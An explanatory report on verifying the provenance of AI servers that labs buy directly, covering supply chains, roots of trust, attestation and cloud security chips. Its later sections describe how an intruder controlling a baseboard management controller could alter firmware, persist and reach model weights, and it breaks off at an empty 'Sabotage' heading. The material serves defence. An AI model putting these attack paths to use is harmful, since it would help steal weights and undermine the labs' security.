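# Checking the provenance of AI servers and accelerators bought directly from manufacturers

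## How does an AI server reach a lab that buys direct?

An AI server is a computer that does most of its work on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. One common type has eight accelerators and two ordinary processors, and a large data center holds thousands of these servers. Most AI labs rent most of the servers they use from a large cloud company such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which designs many of its own servers, orders them from factories and employs people to check what arrives.

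A lab that buys its own servers has to establish each machine's provenance itself. Provenance is the record of where companies made the machine and its parts and who has handled them since. Anyone who held the server along the way had a chance to alter it, and alterations in certain places will remain after the lab wipes the disks and reinstalls all the software. The lab's model weights, the numbers that training produces, are worth stealing, and they are in the servers' memory whenever the model runs.

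The seller is usually an original equipment manufacturer (OEM), a company such as Dell or Supermicro that sells finished servers under its own name. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the physical work, building and often designing servers for others to sell or use.

### The parts that matter

An eight-accelerator server contains two large boards. One carries the accelerators and the switch chips that connect them, and Nvidia sells it as a complete unit called HGX. The server's maker supplies the other, the main board, which holds the CPUs, memory and network cards.

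Nearly every part on both boards runs firmware, which is software stored on the component itself that runs before or beneath the operating system. Network cards, drives and many power supplies have it too. UEFI is the firmware that starts the main processor and loads its operating system, so it runs before any ordinary security software can. The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's board, with its own processor, memory and network connection. An administrator can use it to restart the server, watch its console or replace its firmware remotely, even when the server is switched off. This is useful for managing thousands of machines, but an intruder who gained control of the BMC could do the same things.

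Corrupted firmware can produce a clean report about itself, so engineers pick one component, called the root of trust, and assume that it is correct. It is typically a small chip, or a block inside a larger one, with a key or a fingerprint in memory that nobody can rewrite. At power-on, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware before that piece runs, the first piece checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has subverted the root of trust, the later checks are worthless. Large cloud companies design their own security chips for this job, while an OEM's customer generally takes what the OEM chose.

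The startup checks happen inside the machine, where the buyer can't see them. Attestation gives the buyer the result as a signed report of a device's identity and the firmware it is running. The buyer's software first sends the device a random number, which prevents an old report from being reused. The device computes a hash of its firmware (a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the firmware changes) and signs the hash and the random number together, using a private key unique to that chip. The buyer's software then checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker and compares the hash with the reference measurement, which is the hash the maker publishes for the correct firmware.

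If everything matches, the buyer knows that something holding the right key reported the right fingerprints. The check does not cover parts that the device doesn't measure, such as an extra component on the board, or show whether the maker's original firmware was sound.

### From the foundry to the loading dock

An accelerator begins as a design file. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the file to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. *Vera Rubin*, an industry analysis of Nvidia's newest hardware generation (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), reports that the Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two dies, each about as large as the printing equipment allows. In packaging, the foundry or a specialist firm joins the dies to eight stacks of memory from another supplier and tests the result.

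A dishonest engineer at the designer or the foundry could in theory alter the circuit, and buyers would have no realistic chance of detecting it. But nobody at the foundry knows which lab will get which chip, so the attacker would have to alter a great many chips and get the change past the designer's own tests. Copying keys would attract less notice. Each chip gets its private attestation key around this stage, and if equipment outside the chip generates the key, someone with access to that equipment could keep a copy and later use it to pass off another device as genuine.

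The packaged GPUs go to a contract manufacturer, which solders them to modules and mounts the modules on the HGX board, along with voltage regulators and the flash chips that store firmware. The manufacturer's staff could swap a part, add one, or try to write different firmware into the flash.

The main board is made separately. The OEM or a contract manufacturer designs it, a circuit-board factory etches its copper layers, and an assembly line places thousands of components on it, including the BMC and the flash chips that hold the BMC's firmware and UEFI. Many of the small components come through distributors, where counterfeit and second-hand parts can get in. Someone at the board factory could change the layout, and someone on the assembly line could add an implant, meaning a component or piece of code that secretly gives an attacker access. An attacker can target a particular buyer more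 precisely here than at the foundry, because a production run may be for one server model, and sometimes for one customer.

The contract manufacturer then fits the two boards into a chassis with power supplies and cooling, powers the machine on for the first time, loads firmware and runs stress tests. Workers at this stage have access to the opened machine, tools to write to its flash chips and plenty of time. On the industry's scale of completeness, a complete and tested server is Level 10 (L10), and a filled and cabled rack is Level 11.

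OEM integration overlaps with the previous step. The OEM or the contract manufacturer installs the processors, memory and drives that the customer ordered, loads the OEM's current firmware release, sets the BMC's first password and records serial numbers. Some OEMs also issue a platform certificate, a signed list of the server's parts tied to a key inside the machine. Whoever does this work can change anything in the server. They also write the record that the buyer will later check the delivery against, so if someone swapped a part before integration, the record lists the swapped part as correct.

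Rack integration adds more equipment and sometimes involves another company. The integrator mounts the servers in a rack, adds network switches, power shelves and coolant pipes, and tests everything together. To run the tests, it needs administrator access to every BMC. The switches also have firmware and management controllers, which a buyer who thinks only about servers could easily overlook.

The rack then spends days or weeks in transit, handled by forwarders, airlines, truckers, warehouses and customs. They have less time and fewer tools than the factory had, but they can read the delivery address. Interdiction, which means intercepting a shipment to alter it, happens at this stage.

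At the data center, technicians unpack the rack, connect it and update its firmware. They may work for the lab, the landlord or a contractor hired by either. They keep their access for the life of the machine, and every spare part they install comes through its own supply chain.

Many companies are involved in making an AI server. When Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin generation had entered full production, it counted hundreds of supply partners, 150 of them in Taiwan, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries. Nvidia's sales records may not identify the lab that receives the hardware, because its direct customers include distributors and contract manufacturers. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia's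 books show a Taiwanese buyer for those sales, so someone else has to supply the records that trace the hardware from that buyer to the lab.

### Genuine, unaltered, soundly designed

Buyers ask three questions about a delivered server that sound alike and need different evidence.

Hardware is genuine if the company on the label made it from the listed parts. A counterfeit network card fails this test, as does a used GPU sold as new. Serial numbers, certificates and a chip's own key can help establish whether hardware is genuine.

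A genuine server can still have been altered. For example, a real Dell server can have someone else's code in its baseboard management controller (BMC). Attestation can help check for alterations in the parts it covers, and seals, shipping records and an internal inspection can also help.

A server can arrive exactly as its maker intended and still have a flaw in its BMC firmware that lets an outsider log in. Its parts will match the parts list and every attestation will pass, because the reference version has the same flaw. Guarded trucks and tamper-evident crates don't protect against this either. The buyer can learn much about this risk only by studying the design or the maker's history of finding and fixing flaws.

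### Ways of buying

Most customers buy from an OEM, which chooses the board and its firmware, publishes updates and provides support when something breaks. The customer can hold one company responsible but has little insight into that company's suppliers.

A lab can also buy directly from a contract manufacturer, as the large cloud companies do. It can then specify the main board, the BMC firmware and the inspections, and one fewer company handles the machine. But the lab also has to take on the OEM's work of tracking firmware flaws, producing updates and keeping the parts records, or pay someone else to do it.

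The newest option is a whole rack built to the chip designer's plan. Nvidia's current rack, the VR NVL72, connects 72 GPUs so tightly that they work as a single machine. According to Chu and colleagues, most GPUs of the previous generation, Blackwell, already went into racks of this type, though Nvidia also offers the current generation, Rubin, in eight-GPU servers. The rack holds eighteen flat servers, called trays, with four GPUs each. Each tray's modules plug together without cables, which Nvidia says cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes.

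In November 2025, reports appeared that Nvidia would go further and supply these L10 trays fully assembled, with processors, GPUs, cooling and interfaces in place. An analyst had raised the idea on an earnings call held by Wistron, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and the news site Tom's Hardware relayed a similar claim from J.P. Morgan, which it marked as unofficial. According to TrendForce's summary of the reports, *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025), the tray makes up perhaps 90% of a server's cost, and Nvidia's partners would be left with the outer chassis, the power supplies, and final assembly and testing. Wistron replied that it was still handling the work and saw no major effect on its business.

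There is good evidence that Nvidia controls the design, as predicted. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Nvidia was "asserting even more control over the system and rack level design", leaving the large cloud companies much less room to customize. In October 2026 Nvidia contributed its rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data center hardware designs (电子产品世界, *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计*, 2026). It is less clear who sells the finished tray to whom. Nvidia's list of companies in full production of Vera Rubin systems includes Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, but a company that only fills racks with Nvidia's trays could also appear on it. Wistron's reply is also compatible with Wistron building trays on orders from Nvidia rather than from its own customers.

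A single tray design would make provenance easier to check, because every buyer would have the same thing to compare against and fewer companies would design main boards. But a flaw in that design, or an alteration at the factory that builds it, would reach far more customers. Small buyers also have less say than large ones over what goes in it. The standard tray includes a networking module, BlueField-4, which has its own BMC chip from the Taiwanese company Aspeed. Chu and colleagues expected most of the large cloud companies to replace that module with their own or a simpler card, and CoreWeave and other small cloud companies to keep it. A lab without a hardware team would probably keep it too.

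### Who buys this way in late 2026

Leading labs still rarely buy servers outright. Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a set of estimates from September by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI listed OpenAI's main providers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's as Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave joining in 2026.

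A lab's control over a server depends on whether it owns, specifies or rents the machine. A lab that owns its servers can open them, refuse delivery, or take a sample apart. A lab that specifies a server owned by another company decides what goes into it, but can inspect it only if the contract allows. A lab that rents a server uses it for a set term and sees what the owner chooses to show. News reports tend to use "its own data centers" for all three arrangements.

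xAI is the clearest owner. It has been part of SpaceX since February 2, 2026, as recorded in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and The Information described its strategy as building, running and powering its own data centers where rivals lean on partners. Elon Musk said in June 2024 that Dell was assembling half of the racks for the company's supercomputer, later called Colossus, and Supermicro the other half. StorageNewsletter gave the size of the first Colossus site as 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the equivalent of 27,500 eight-GPU servers, and SpaceX's spending on data centers as about $13 billion in 2025. Nobody inspects that many machines by hand.

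In passages quoted by Tom's Hardware, SpaceX told investors that it buys all its GPUs by individual purchase order and has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. It also said that only a few qualified companies can supply the servers and network equipment. A purchase order can include conditions about provenance, but a customer that is short of chips and has few other suppliers is not well placed to insist on them.

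A competitor, Anthropic, now uses some of this hardware. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic therefore relies on whatever checks SpaceX made, if any, when the Dell and Supermicro racks arrived.

OpenAI mostly specifies what its partners build and buy. It had hoped to build its own one-gigawatt data center in Milam County, Texas, but settled in January 2026 for a deal in which SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, builds and operates the site. OpenAI controls the design of the clusters, racks, cooling and power, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which drew on reporting by The Information. Tom's Hardware took this to mean full say over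 all hardware decisions. That may be too strong, because a company can design the racks without choosing the BMC firmware in the servers. The same article noted that OpenAI's Nvidia purchases were still going through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Oracle, so those partners placed the orders. OpenAI has since moved closer to ownership. It will lead both design and finance for a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia that should open in 2028, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

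The name of Anthropic's newer approach, Anthropic Direct, can mislead, because Anthropic leases the computing hardware. Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, as Forlini (2026) explained in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Payments under the five-year hardware lease come to $125.2 billion before interest. In August, before the October prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the asset manager Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and the Singaporean investor GIC would own a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, to develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic.

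Anthropic has committed far more money to leases than to purchases. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The owner of leased chips may be a company that exists only to hold them, and such a company is unlikely to have anyone who can read a firmware measurement. Epoch AI described one such arrangement, in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a dedicated vehicle that owns more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic.

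Anthropic's agreement with the chip designer AMD looks more like buying. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* described it as a deal to purchase up to two gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, which would run from 2027 in data centers the companies had not yet chosen. It was therefore also undecided who would receive and check the machines.

The newer disclosures don't overturn Epoch AI's September finding. Anthropic's first dedicated facility started operating in 2026, with a company called Fluidstack among the providers of development and operations, but Anthropic leases the chips for such facilities. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on the revised prospectus of November 2, still lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom leases as the main sources of longer-term committed supply. However, a lab can no longer assume that the server's owner has expertise in hardware security.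 Google has its own hardware security team, but a landlord or a financing vehicle may not.

Anthropic expects the direct share to grow and more of its spending to go into equipment. Global Data Center Hub reported that it arranges its computing 12 to 18 months before the capacity becomes available. A right to see factory records, run attestation or open a machine therefore has to be in the contract a year or more before the first rack arrives.

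## What do cloud companies' own boards give that an OEM server does not?

The security chips in Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's own servers check the firmware before the main processor runs it, and the cloud company decides which firmware passes. Many OEM servers now make similar checks at startup, but the OEM or its chip supplier decides what passes. Most of the cloud companies' advantage comes from this control and from knowing which chips to expect before a server arrives.

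### How each company's server starts

An ordinary server keeps its startup firmware in a small flash chip, which the processor reads soon after power comes on. Many servers also have a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and records fingerprints of the software that runs. The TPM is not between the processor and the flash, so it cannot stop altered firmware from running. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) explains that Google placed its Titan chip between the two for this reason. Google also wired Titan into the board's reset circuit, so the chip can stop the machine at any time.

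Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes the order in which a server starts up. While the processor waits in reset, Titan runs code from memory that nobody can rewrite and tests its own memory for tampering. Titan then checks the signature on its own firmware and loads that firmware. Next, it reads the processor's firmware from the flash and checks that signature too. Until this check succeeds, the processor can't read the flash and Titan doesn't let it start. Google signs both pieces of firmware and keeps the key for Titan's firmware in an offline device that several people must unlock together.

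If the signature is wrong, the processor doesn't start. Google has another control for machines that start but load the wrong software, such as an old operating system kernel with a known flaw. Every machine needs a private key and a certificate to communicate with the others in Google's data centers. Google stores both encrypted, and Titan decrypts them only if the fingerprints of the software loaded at startup match the versions Google chose for that machine. A machine with the wrong software gets no work until automated systems repair it.

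Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs customers' programs on a server's main board and uses separate Nitro Cards for networking, storage and management. AWS designs the cards' main chips and writes their firmware. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the Controller first checks its own firmware, beginning with code built into its chip. If the firmware is unchanged, the Controller can decrypt the data it needs to continue. If it has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. The Controller then verifies UEFI, the BMC's firmware and all the other system firmware. A security chip on the main board holds the processors and the BMC in reset until this is done.

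The BMC has to wait as well. This matters because on an ordinary server the BMC often starts first and then allows the processor to start, as Frazelle explains in *Securing the Boot Process*.

Microsoft's Cerberus chip, whose design the company promoted as an industry standard, intercepts the processor's access to the flash, as Titan does (Microsoft, 2018). Cerberus checks firmware, including that of the BMC and peripherals such as network cards, against a list of authorized versions. It sends the results to Microsoft's attestation service, which admits a machine to Azure, the company's cloud, only if it passes. Each Cerberus chip has its own identity, backed by a chain of certificates that leads to Microsoft, according to the company's *Project Cerberus*.

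Microsoft published the Cerberus specification, so other companies can use it. But a technical guide titled *Project Cerberus* lists the OEM as supplying both the checking code and the database of approved signatures. An owner could therefore have a server with Cerberus but no control over which firmware it accepts.

### Holding the keys and removing functions

Intel's Boot Guard does part of the same job on many servers that OEMs sell. The manufacturer permanently writes a public key into the machine, and the processor rejects UEFI firmware without a matching signature. Only Intel or the manufacturer has the signing key, as Frazelle pointed out, so the board won't start if a buyer installs open-source firmware. Boot Guard also doesn't cover the BMC or the network card, which McCune and Altherr gave as one of Google's reasons for adding a separate chip.

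Controlling the keys is most useful when someone finds a flaw. Google can write a fix, sign it and issue new credentials that only corrected machines can decrypt. This works even for flaws in Titan's own firmware, because the chip derives its keys partly from the firmware's version number and older versions can't produce the newer keys. An OEM's customer has to wait for the OEM to publish a fix. It can still keep unpatched machines off its network, but it has to build its own system to do that.

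A company that writes its own firmware can also leave out functions it doesn't need. Google removes debug ports from its boards and makes the serial consoles read-only. When a machine is on, its BMC accepts only two encrypted protocols, one of them Google's own. AWS's stripped-down hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, has no networking, no general file system and no way for anyone to log in. The Nitro Controller waits for authenticated commands and never opens an outbound connection, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. An OEM can't remove as much, because some of its customers use functions that others would remove. A buyer can switch off many of these functions in the settings, but their code remains on the server.

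Google also runs some machines on commercial boards from other companies, including those behind a service called X4. On these machines, Google's own processor relays the management traffic and handles authentication and encryption, so Google doesn't rely on the boards' management features for security. An OEM buyer can partly copy this approach by letting administrators reach the BMCs only through a gateway the buyer controls.

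Cloud companies don't write all the firmware in their servers. The flash that Titan checks can include code for Intel's Management Engine, a small computer inside Intel's chipsets. Titan can confirm that this code is the version Google expected, but Intel wrote it and has to fix any flaws in it. The same is true of Nvidia's firmware on an Nvidia GPU. As Nvidia takes over more of the tray and rack design, less of an AI server is the cloud company's own work.

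A company can sign its own firmware without designing a security chip. Cloudflare's *Armed to Boot* describes how the company, which provides internet services and operates its own servers, began signing the UEFI firmware for its AMD machines. To do the same, a lab would need a similar arrangement with its suppliers. McCune and Altherr warned that smaller organizations cannot use the processor makers' features because they require such business deals.

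### Suppliers and factory records

Google designs its own server boards and network equipment, vets its component suppliers, and audits the components' security with them. Microsoft requires its hardware suppliers to carry out design reviews, firmware reviews and penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in). A company that contracts directly with a board maker can require such checks in the contract and specify the exact parts. An OEM's customer normally has no such contract. Cloud companies also buy large numbers of identical machines, so one that differs is easier to notice.

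Google also guards against copied keys when each Titan chip gets its identity. The chips go through an automated machine in a locked room with four cameras and no people. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses, so the factory equipment never has a copy. The equipment collects the matching public key, signs the record and sends it to a Google database. When a new server joins Google's network, Google looks up its Titan chip in that database.

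Microsoft's Project Odyssey applies the same idea to the journey from the factory. Suppliers upload a signed list of the identities of security chips such as Cerberus to a database that reveals tampering. Suppliers and Microsoft can then check the identities as factories assemble boards, servers and racks. The racks go through more checks when they arrive at the data center, and each server must pass attestation before it handles customers' work and periodically afterwards. Lenovo, which is an OEM, uses the process in its component and system factories.

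The identity check should catch a swapped motherboard, because the replacement won't have a registered chip. Like attestation, it wouldn't catch an extra component on the board. It also depends on the suppliers' honesty, because they provide the original list. Some OEMs sell a version of this record as platform certificates, but the OEM runs the factory checks, and the buyer usually sees the result only at delivery.

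### Caliptra and where to find it

Titan and Cerberus have typically been separate chips, connected to the flash and the processor by wires on the board. Google acknowledges that an attacker with physical access can get around a separate chip by tampering with those wires. Caliptra is a root of trust built into the CPU, GPU or drive controller, so it has no exposed wires to attack. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia announced it in 2022. Russinovich's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes it as an open-source block that chip designers can reuse.

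A chip with Caliptra can attest to its own firmware. Outsiders can study the design, and buyers could check chips from several companies in much the same way. Caliptra also takes up little space. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, puts the complete version at about 1.6 million logic gates, a tiny part of a GPU with hundreds of billions of transistors.

Caliptra could give ordinary buyers some of the control that cloud companies have. Its firmware file has a place for the owner's signature, according to the specification from CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts the project. Version 2.1 also supports transferring ownership. In principle, a lab could have its accelerators reject any firmware it hadn't approved, but the chip's maker would have to offer this to customers of the lab's size.

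It is much harder to say which products on sale in 2026 contain Caliptra. Bryankel reported "broad adoption" of the first version but named no CPU, GPU or drive that a customer could order. The drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop version 2.1's scheme for managing drives' encryption keys. That makes their future drives reasonable candidates, but it doesn't establish that any of them will contain Caliptra, just as Nvidia's role as a founder doesn't establish that a particular Nvidia GPU does.

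According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), any chip designer can use Caliptra, but the four founding companies decide who may use the trademark. A buyer should ask for the exact part number and the Caliptra version, and ask whether the maker has a trademark license and who holds the firmware keys. Without those answers, it is safer to assume that the server doesn't have Caliptra.

### The case for OEM servers

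Custom boards come from many of the same factories as OEM boards. Quanta worked with Microsoft on a server chassis, and Lenovo supplies Azure. Microsoft lists firmware tampering, hardware tampering and spyware among the risks in Azure's supply chain. A board made for a single customer is also easier for an attacker to target than a standard one.

Custom boards also get less outside scrutiny. Anyone can buy a Dell or Supermicro server, take it apart and publish what they find, but a researcher can't order a Nitro Card. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the cloud companies, which explain what their checks should do but say little about what those checks have caught. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Hardware Security to Help Thwart the World's 3rd Largest GDP* noted that Microsoft is more open than some of its competitors. AWS (2026) lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC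 Group that affirmed its claims about Nitro. That review covered the architecture, so it could have found a weak design but not a particular card altered at the factory.

OEMs publish advisories that name the affected models, and they have thousands of customers, any of whom may notice a fault. A cloud company can fix a flaw in its own board without disclosing it. A long list of OEM advisories may therefore reflect closer scrutiny rather than worse engineering. Researchers have also found serious flaws in OpenBMC, the open-source BMC firmware that several large operators use.

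Building a custom board is also difficult. McCune and Altherr reported that putting Titan in front of the flash slowed startup and required unusual reset wiring. Google was unsure enough about the result that it designed its boards to work without Titan there. A lab that ordered a few thousand custom servers would face similar engineering problems with far fewer people, and nobody else would be using the board and reporting its faults. For most labs, a well-supported OEM server is probably safer than a custom board.

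Some of the cloud companies' work is now available to everyone. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project set up OCP SAFE, a program in which approved outside firms review the security of a device's firmware, according to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*. Microsoft says anyone who buys the device can use the reviews. Intel and Lattice Semiconductor also sell products that help OEMs detect corrupted firmware and restore a good copy.

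The cloud companies' advantage is therefore greatest against altered or outdated firmware, and smaller against an added component or a dishonest factory.

| What a cloud company has | Can an OEM buyer get it? | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks before the processor starts | Yes, on many models | Ask which parts the checks cover and who holds the keys |
| Outside review of the firmware | Yes, for some devices | Ask for an OCP SAFE assessment |
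| Factory record of parts | Partly | Order platform certificates where the OEM offers them |
| Network access only for machines that pass attestation | Partly | Run an attestation service, for the parts that support it |
| A BMC with few functions | Partly | Switch off unused services and put a gateway in front |
| Its own signing key for UEFI | Rarely | Negotiate with the OEM before ordering |
| The right to write and sign the BMC's firmware | Not on a standard OEM server | Buy from a contract manufacturer and take on the maintenance |
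| Its own identity checks at each factory stage | No | Rely on the OEM's checks and its records |

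## What can an attacker do from the baseboard management controller?

An attacker who controls the BMC can do almost anything an administrator standing at the server could do, except remove parts. Stealing model weights or secretly sabotaging a training run takes further steps, some of which a lab can block.

### How the BMC is connected

Besides its own processor and memory, the BMC has flash storage, a list of user accounts and usually a copy of Linux, according to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference. The BMC runs on standby power, so it stays on whenever the server is plugged in. Security software on the main processor can't see what the BMC is running.

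Some BMCs have their own network port, which lets the owner keep them on a separate network. Others share the server's port, so their traffic passes through the server's network card and only the firewall rules written for the server apply to it. Many boards support both arrangements, and an administrator can switch between them with a command. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) describes how sharing a port causes accidents. If a BMC's settings reset, it can request an address from whatever network the cable leads to, which is sometimes the public internet.

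Inside the server, the BMC has several links to the rest of the machine. They vary by model.

| Link | What administrators use it for | What an attacker could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Power control | Restarting a server that has hung | Stopping a job or forcing a restart |
| USB | A remote keyboard and a virtual disk | Typing at the console, or starting another operating system |
| The flash that holds UEFI | Updating firmware and settings | Changing how the server starts |
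| PCIe, the fast internal connection | The remote display | Reading and writing main memory, on some models |
| Sensor links to the processor | Reading temperatures and capping power | Slowing the processor down |
| The system interface | Letting the operating system configure the BMC | Taking over the BMC from the operating system |

An attacker can also go from the operating system to the BMC. On many servers, someone with full control of the operating system can add a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware without knowing any BMC password. An intruder who gets in through ordinary software can therefore keep access through the BMC after the lab reinstalls the software.

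The BMC also communicates with network cards, power supplies and GPUs over a shared management bus. It requests a description from each part, and Moore reports that nothing on this bus verifies where the replies come from. Some BMCs mishandle malformed replies. A counterfeit or second-hand network card could therefore attack the BMC from inside the server, which gives buyers another reason to care about the origin of minor parts.

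### From a login to altered firmware

An attacker with a stolen BMC password can erase the server and install other software without exploiting a flaw, because the BMC is designed to allow both. This attack would be easy to notice.

Many server makers use BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that Nvidia's security researchers found 18 flaws in this firmware and wrote nine working exploits. Once they controlled the BMC, they used its remote keyboard to change the server's startup options and got a command prompt in the main operating system without a password. The disk was unencrypted, so they could read it. They also found that the BMC could write directly to the flash that holds UEFI's settings, and used this to turn off Secure Boot, the feature that blocks unsigned operating systems. AMI fixed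 the flaws, which Moore's slides date to 2023.

A root of trust that checks UEFI's code might not have caught that last change, because the team altered stored settings rather than code. But a server's TPM normally records whether Secure Boot was on, so a lab would see the change if it compared those records with what it expects.

Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks does not remove changes to the BMC's own firmware, because the BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are on a separate chip. A firmware update may not remove them either. On many servers the BMC carries out the update and then reports its own version number, so a malicious version can skip the update and report success.

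Attackers have used this trick on working servers. In 2021 Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, reported a rootkit (malware that hides itself from a machine's owner) that it named iLOBleed. It was in iLO 4, the BMC in one generation of HPE servers. According to Moore, the rootkit had been in place since about 2020, could wipe the server's disks on command, and faked updates while staying in place. An owner could have replaced the disks, reinstalled everything and updated the BMC, and still had an infected server. iLOBleed is good evidence that BMC malware can persist for a long time in real use, but not that servers were tampered with before delivery, since an intruder could install altered iLO 4 firmware on a server already running.

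Moore also found a way for an attacker to persist without changing the firmware. About four generations of one maker's BMCs would accept a doctored backup of their settings and then run the attacker's code at every startup. A factory reset didn't remove the code. Because the firmware is unchanged, a check of only its fingerprint would pass.

The same problem affects labs that lease servers. In 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, showed that a customer renting a whole server from a cloud company could leave altered BMC firmware behind for the next customer. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* calls this work Cloudborne. A lab that takes over a machine from an earlier tenant needs to know who had administrator access to it, as well as who built and shipped it.

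### Reaching the weights

While a model runs, most of its weights are in the accelerators' own memory. They also pass through main memory as the server loads them, and a copy is in storage somewhere. The BMC has no ordinary connection to the accelerators' memory, so an attacker would usually reach that memory through the main operating system.

The simplest attack involves restarting the server. A restart erases the weights from memory, so the attacker would alter the startup settings or the operating system, let the server rejoin the cluster and wait for the lab's software to load the model again. The attacker's code would then have the same access as the lab's own administrators. Someone may notice the restart, particularly if it interrupts a training job. But hardware fails often in large clusters, so an engineer who sees a server drop out and come back may not investigate.

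Encrypted disks and Secure Boot make this harder, provided that the BMC can't switch Secure Boot off unnoticed. Google gives a server its credentials only after the server's startup software passes a check. That would be better still, because the altered server would start but wouldn't receive the weights.

On some models an attacker could read main memory through the BMC without a restart. The BMC in HPE's iLO 4 servers has a 16-megabyte window onto main memory, and the operating system can't detect when the BMC uses it. In 2019 researchers used this window to recover the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from a server it had locked. Other work that year found similar access on Dell's iDRAC. Moore's slides include both examples and describe Supermicro servers with Aspeed chips as harder to attack this way. On those servers, the attacker first has to change protection settings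 in the BMC and restart the server. The server can also block access with its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory each device may reach.

If the 16-megabyte window covers the right part of the running operating system, an attacker who can write to memory can alter that part to make the operating system copy out a model's weights. The attacker then doesn't have to copy the weights through the window, which is tiny compared with the terabyte that a large model's weights can take up.

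The attacker then has to get the data out of the building. A typical one-gigabit BMC port would need a little over two hours to send a terabyte at full speed. That much traffic should stand out on a network that normally carries sensor readings and console sessions, if anyone is monitoring it. An attacker who controls the main operating system could instead use the server's much faster data network, where a terabyte stands out less.

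Moore divides a full attack into five steps, from getting a first session to controlling the host (the main server). Chains of flaws often led to full control of the BMC's operating system. Getting from there into its firmware was hard, and getting from the firmware to the host was harder. This is consistent with Nvidia's result, because its team used the remote keyboard, which reaches the host by design, on a server with Secure Boot off and an unencrypted disk.

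### Where memory encryption would stop the attacker

Server processors offer two kinds of memory encryption, and only one gives much protection against the BMC. The simpler kind encrypts everything in the memory modules with a key held in the processor, which protects against someone who removes the modules and reads them elsewhere. But the BMC, like any device that reads memory over PCIe, goes through the processor's memory controller and gets the decrypted data.

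Confidential computing, which AMD sells as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX, gives better protection. The processor gives a virtual machine protected memory that other software and unapproved devices can't read, even if they fully control the rest of the server. A BMC reading main memory would therefore get nothing useful. Recent Nvidia GPUs can extend this protection to their own memory and encrypt the data that passes between them and the processor.

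The attacker could respond by changing a UEFI setting to turn confidential computing off, then restarting the server. The server could then no longer produce the attestation the lab expects. The failed attestation stops the theft only if the lab keeps the weights encrypted in storage and gives the key only to servers that pass attestation. If the loading software loads the weights even when attestation fails, the attacker still gets them.

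### The controller on Nvidia's accelerator board

The accelerator board has its own management controller, which Nvidia calls the HGX Management Controller (HMC). The HMC monitors the GPUs and updates their firmware, and the BMC on the main board relays commands to it. A buyer might hope that an attacker who controls the BMC would still have to break into the HMC separately.

On some recent systems that hope was wrong. A flaw listed in the public register of known flaws as CVE-2025-23337 could let an administrator of the BMC become an administrator of the HMC. Mondoo's *CVE 2025 23337* lists GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, all from the Blackwell generation, as affected. According to the same source, an attacker could run their own code, interrupt service, disclose information and tamper with data. The severity score is a moderate 6.7 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already control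 the BMC, so the score is less reassuring to a lab worried that its BMCs may be compromised.

An attacker who controls the HMC could interfere with updates or give the lab false readings about its accelerators. They still wouldn't control the GPUs, because a GPU checks the signature on its own firmware and the HMC can't simply give it altered code. Theft of weights is also a less realistic worry, since "information disclosure" could mean many things and Mondoo's entry doesn't mention anyone reading weights from a GPU's memory.

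### Sabotage

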